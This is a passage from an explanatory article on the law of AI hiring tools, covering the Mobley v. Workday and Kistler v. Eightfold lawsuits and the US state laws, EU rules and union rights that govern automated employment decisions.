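The plaintiffs' lawyers were slow to gather that evidence. Workday gave them a customer list on 7 October, but in January 2026, two days before the deadline to ask for a class action, they had sent no subpoenas to Workday's customers. They also seemed to have left whole sets of documents unopened for months. Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, 2026). She questioned whether they could represent so many people without changing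 their approach or bringing in help, but she set aside the deadline.

On 6 March Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA (HR Dive, 2026). The point is unsettled, because two federal appeals courts that Workday cited, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that only existing employees can. An applicant who made the same argument in Chicago or Atlanta, which those courts cover, would lose. Lin found the EEOC's long-standing view that the law protects applicants persuasive, so the agency's older position is still helping plaintiffs after its change of policy. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, reasoning that this wouldn't speed up the case, according to Law360's running list of rulings, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

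On 29 May a second judge, Laurel Beeler, decided what evidence the plaintiffs could have. Maatman, Brown and Underwood of Duane Morris, a law firm that advises employers, explain the ruling in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday did not have to hand over the results of its bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, and Workday did not give up that protection by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet. Workday did have to produce the workforce reports it files with the government, because it uses the same AI tools on its own applicants.

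Workday can therefore tell the public that it rigorously tests its products while the plaintiffs can't see the results. Maatman and colleagues conclude that companies should have their lawyers direct such testing. If many companies follow this advice, workers will have the most trouble obtaining the most informative audits.

On 22 June Lin let claims under California's own discrimination law go forward, even for people who lived and applied outside the state. Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its Californian headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin relied on a 2023 decision in which California's highest court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's law. The state claims give the plaintiffs a route that doesn't depend on the ADEA argument.

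The same order allowed a claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma. She alleges that the software can treat medical leave, or a pattern of treatment and recovery, as a sign of poor health. Lin had dismissed an earlier version because it contained no facts about how this would work. She also threw out a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

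### Did the software ever score the 15,000?

More than 15,000 people joined the age collective. The lawyers publicised the notice in KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. It invited anyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 to send in a form by 7 March 2026. Applicants can't know whether an employer had switched on the AI features, so they could join without knowing whether they met Lin's definition.

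On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective. It argued that "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the members, and that none had shown an injury traceable to Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes this filing and a second from the same day. Workday pointed to the plaintiffs' own statements, which described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. It added that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data did not include it, and had declined to give an opinion on causation.

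The plaintiffs rely on Lin's earlier reasoning. Their claim covers only people whose applications went through the AI, and they say those people competed at a disadvantage whatever each employer did with the result. The plaintiffs asked for the records that could show who was scored. In 2025 Lin thought Workday could probably supply them, since it stored the applicants' data and its contracts allowed disclosure under a court order. A year later Beeler ruled that Workday didn't control its customers' data in the legal sense, because it had no right to demand the data from them. Meanwhile, some customers had responded to subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

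A rough calculation partly supports both sides. About 18% of the employers in those statements had a challenged feature switched on, so a single application would usually have gone to an employer without one. But someone who had applied to ten of these employers, chosen at random, would have had an 87% chance of reaching at least one that did. Even then, the software might not have scored that application, or might have rated it "strong". Workday is probably right that many people joined without proof that they qualify, but the missing records don't show that these people were unaffected by the software.

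The comparison of the 112 employers with the others is also weaker evidence than it seems. Most applications fail at any employer, so both groups would reject or ignore many applicants. Testing whether the features mattered would require comparing how often each group rejected older applicants with similar qualifications.

### One practice or thousands?

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs had asked for a class action as well as a collective. A class action would include everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, and the proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposes this in its second November filing, describing the classes as millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years, and itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

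Both sides can use the same Supreme Court case, Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011). About 1.5 million women had accused Wal-Mart of discrimination in pay and promotion, and the court refused to let them sue as one class because thousands of local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. Workday argues that its situation is similar, because each customer switches the features on, configures them and decides whom to reject. It also says that two companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data. HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, built Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters.

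In 2025, Lin quoted a different passage from Wal-Mart, in which the Supreme Court noted that applicants would have a common claim if an employer gave them all the same biased test. She compared the AI features to such a test and wrote that uneven effects across employers would not defeat the claim if the net effect could be proved. Proving it could be hard, because low ratios in individual positions can disappear in the overall figure, as they did in the study of pymetrics by Bommasani and colleagues. The plaintiffs' results could therefore depend on how they grouped the jobs. The complaint alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics. Workday's lawyers told the court, without offering evidence, that the feature only connects to other companies' products.

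Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members can still sue individually, although few would find that worth the cost. If she keeps it together, the plaintiffs will still have to prove that the software disadvantaged them, and Workday can defend its reasons.

### Eightfold and the credit-report law

Kistler v. Eightfold AI, a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, does not depend on proving discrimination. Job applicants allege that Eightfold, which also sells the project marketplace described earlier, gathered information about them from unverified third parties without their knowledge and ranked them by their "likelihood of success", according to HR Dive. They argue that these rankings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as credit reports are.

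If they are right, an employer would have to tell an applicant in a separate document that it will obtain such a report, and get permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer would have to provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights. The company that produced the report would have to investigate a disputed item, normally within 30 days, and correct it if it is wrong. For example, someone whose profile listed a job she had never held could have it removed before the employer decided. People could also sue, and for wilful violations a court could award each person between $100 and $1,000 without proof of loss.

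The dispute will probably depend on whether the Act covers Eightfold. The Act applies to companies that assemble or evaluate information about people in order to supply reports to others. A company that only provides software for an employer to analyse its own applicants' résumés could argue that it doesn't do this. Eightfold told Reuters that its platform uses data that candidates share or its customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media. If that is accurate, it weakens the comparison with a credit bureau.

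In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the Fair Credit Reporting Act, advised that the Act can cover algorithmic scores used for hiring and promotion. The bureau withdrew that advice in May 2025, but courts can still interpret the Act that way.

Like Europe's access rights, the Act would help applicants find factual mistakes more than bias. It also has no rule against accurate scores that disadvantage a group.

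### What the newer laws give a worker

Several states and the EU have written rules specifically for these systems. The rules differ most in whether workers can take action over a breach themselves.

| Law | What it gives a worker | Who can act on a breach | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Ban on AI with a discriminatory effect, and notice that the employer uses AI | The worker, through the state agency and then in court | January 2026 |
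| California, civil rights rules | Discrimination law applied to automated systems, with four years of records | The worker, through the state agency and then in court | October 2025 |
| California, privacy rules | Notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or human appeal with exceptions | State regulators | January 2027 |
| Colorado | Notice, reasons, correction of data and human review | State attorney general | January 2027 |
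| Connecticut | No "AI did it" defence, and later a description of the tool | The worker, under existing discrimination law | October 2026, notice from October 2027 |
| EU data protection law | Limits on solely automated decisions, and human review | The worker in court, or the data protection authority | 2018 |
| EU AI Act | Notice, and an explanation of the AI's role | National authorities, to which the worker can complain | December 2027 |
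| EU platform work directive | Reasons, human review, and correction or compensation | The worker, once national law allows it | December 2026 |

Illinois and California mostly build on discrimination law that workers could already use. The Illinois law also bars employers from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. California's civil rights rules require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years. That could matter a great deal to a plaintiff like Mobley, who needs to show what happened to an application from several years ago.

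California's privacy rules would give Ruth more information, but they cover only systems that replace human decision-making or come close to it. They may not apply to an employer whose recruiters consider the score along with other evidence. Covered employers can also refuse an opt-out if they offer an appeal to a person with the power to change the decision.

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have required vendors and employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes the replacement as still imposing a duty of reasonable care, but the new act appears to drop that duty and rely on the rights in the table.

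Under a Connecticut law signed in May 2026, an employer's use of automated technology is no defence to a discrimination claim. The law covers any output that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, a test that is easier to meet than the one in New York City's audit law. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

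Giving employers a possible defence based on their testing could counteract the incentive to keep tests secret through legal privilege. An employer that wants credit for its testing has to show the results, and it generally can't rely on them in court while claiming that they are privileged. Vendors would face the same choice, and those with poor results would presumably keep them secret.

Employers object that every state has its own definitions and deadlines, so one national vacancy may need several notices. Many also can't test a model they don't own. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required human review of automated dismissals and discipline, objecting that it would impose notices on businesses that used even harmless tools. His objection has some merit, since a notice on every job advert that the employer "may use AI" would tell an applicant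 very little. But it is weaker against a right to reasons after a rejection, which applies only when something has gone wrong for a particular person.

### Europe's limits on automated decisions

European workers can challenge the decision itself, as well as any discrimination. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law permits them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the employer relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person explain their side, contest the decision and have a human review it.

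Employers can avoid these limits by having a person make the decision, but the Dutch ruling on Uber shows that a symbolic check isn't enough.

In discrimination cases, European law helps workers more than American law does when a system is secret. Under the EU's equality directives, once a worker establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed secrecy to count among those facts. In 1989 it considered a pay system at the Danish company Danfoss that employees couldn't understand and under which women earned less on average. It held that the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. In 2012 it ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in Germany whom a company had rejected twice without an interview. The court decided that she had no right to see the successful applicant's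 file, but that a judge could consider the company's refusal to disclose any information.

Neither case involved software, but the reasoning would apply to an unexplained score. If Ruth worked in Denmark, she would first have to show that women in her company scored lower on average. The employer would then have trouble defending a model it couldn't explain.

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems before anyone is harmed. It classes as high-risk most systems that filter applications, evaluate candidates, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor performance, or allocate work on the basis of people's behaviour or traits. Vendors will have to examine their training data for bias, document the system and design it so that a person can oversee it. Employers will have to keep records, assign trained people to oversee the system, and tell workers and their representatives before introducing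 it. People affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in it. The Act gives them no right to compensation, so they would have to claim it under the GDPR or equality law.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 after companies complained that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this ban as protecting job applicants too.

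The platform work directive gives the most detailed rights, but only to people who work through platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers, including the genuinely self-employed. A platform must explain the main criteria of its automated systems, and a person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons and, if she asks for a review, reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. Foodinho's standardised messages to riders it had blocked would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

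Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. A worker generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until her country has done this, so riders in countries that missed the deadline have to wait.

### What unions and works councils can obtain

Workers can get some things as a group that none of them could get alone. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing a technical system that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance. The employer also needs the council's agreement to guidelines for choosing people for hiring, transfer or dismissal, even if it uses AI to draw them up. If the two sides can't agree, a joint committee with a neutral chair decides. The council can bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. Ruth's works council could refuse a promotion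 score until the insurer agreed to publish pass rates for men and women, or to let employees see and correct their data.

Spain requires employers to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or who gets and keeps a job. The platform work directive also gives representatives the right to an expert, and the platform must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. These rights help applicants rejected by screening software only if the representatives also consider the interests of future colleagues.

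American unions have to win such terms in bargaining. A typical union contract lets an employer dismiss people only for just cause and sends disputes to an independent arbitrator, who can ask what a score means and whether anyone checked it. This gives private employees protection close to what Houston's teachers had under the Constitution. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS, for example, generally prevents the company from dismissing a driver based solely on GPS data, except in cases of dishonesty.

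Employers must also give a union the information it needs to handle a complaint, but the Supreme Court limited this duty in Detroit Edison v. NLRB (1979). The power company had used aptitude tests to fill better jobs, and every applicant from the union's group had failed. The union asked for the questions and the scores. The court held that the company could withhold the questions to protect the test, and named employees' scores unless those employees consented. A vendor could make a similar argument about its model today, though a union could still get the scores if all its members agreed to release them. Fewer than one in ten private-sector employees in the United States belongs to a union.
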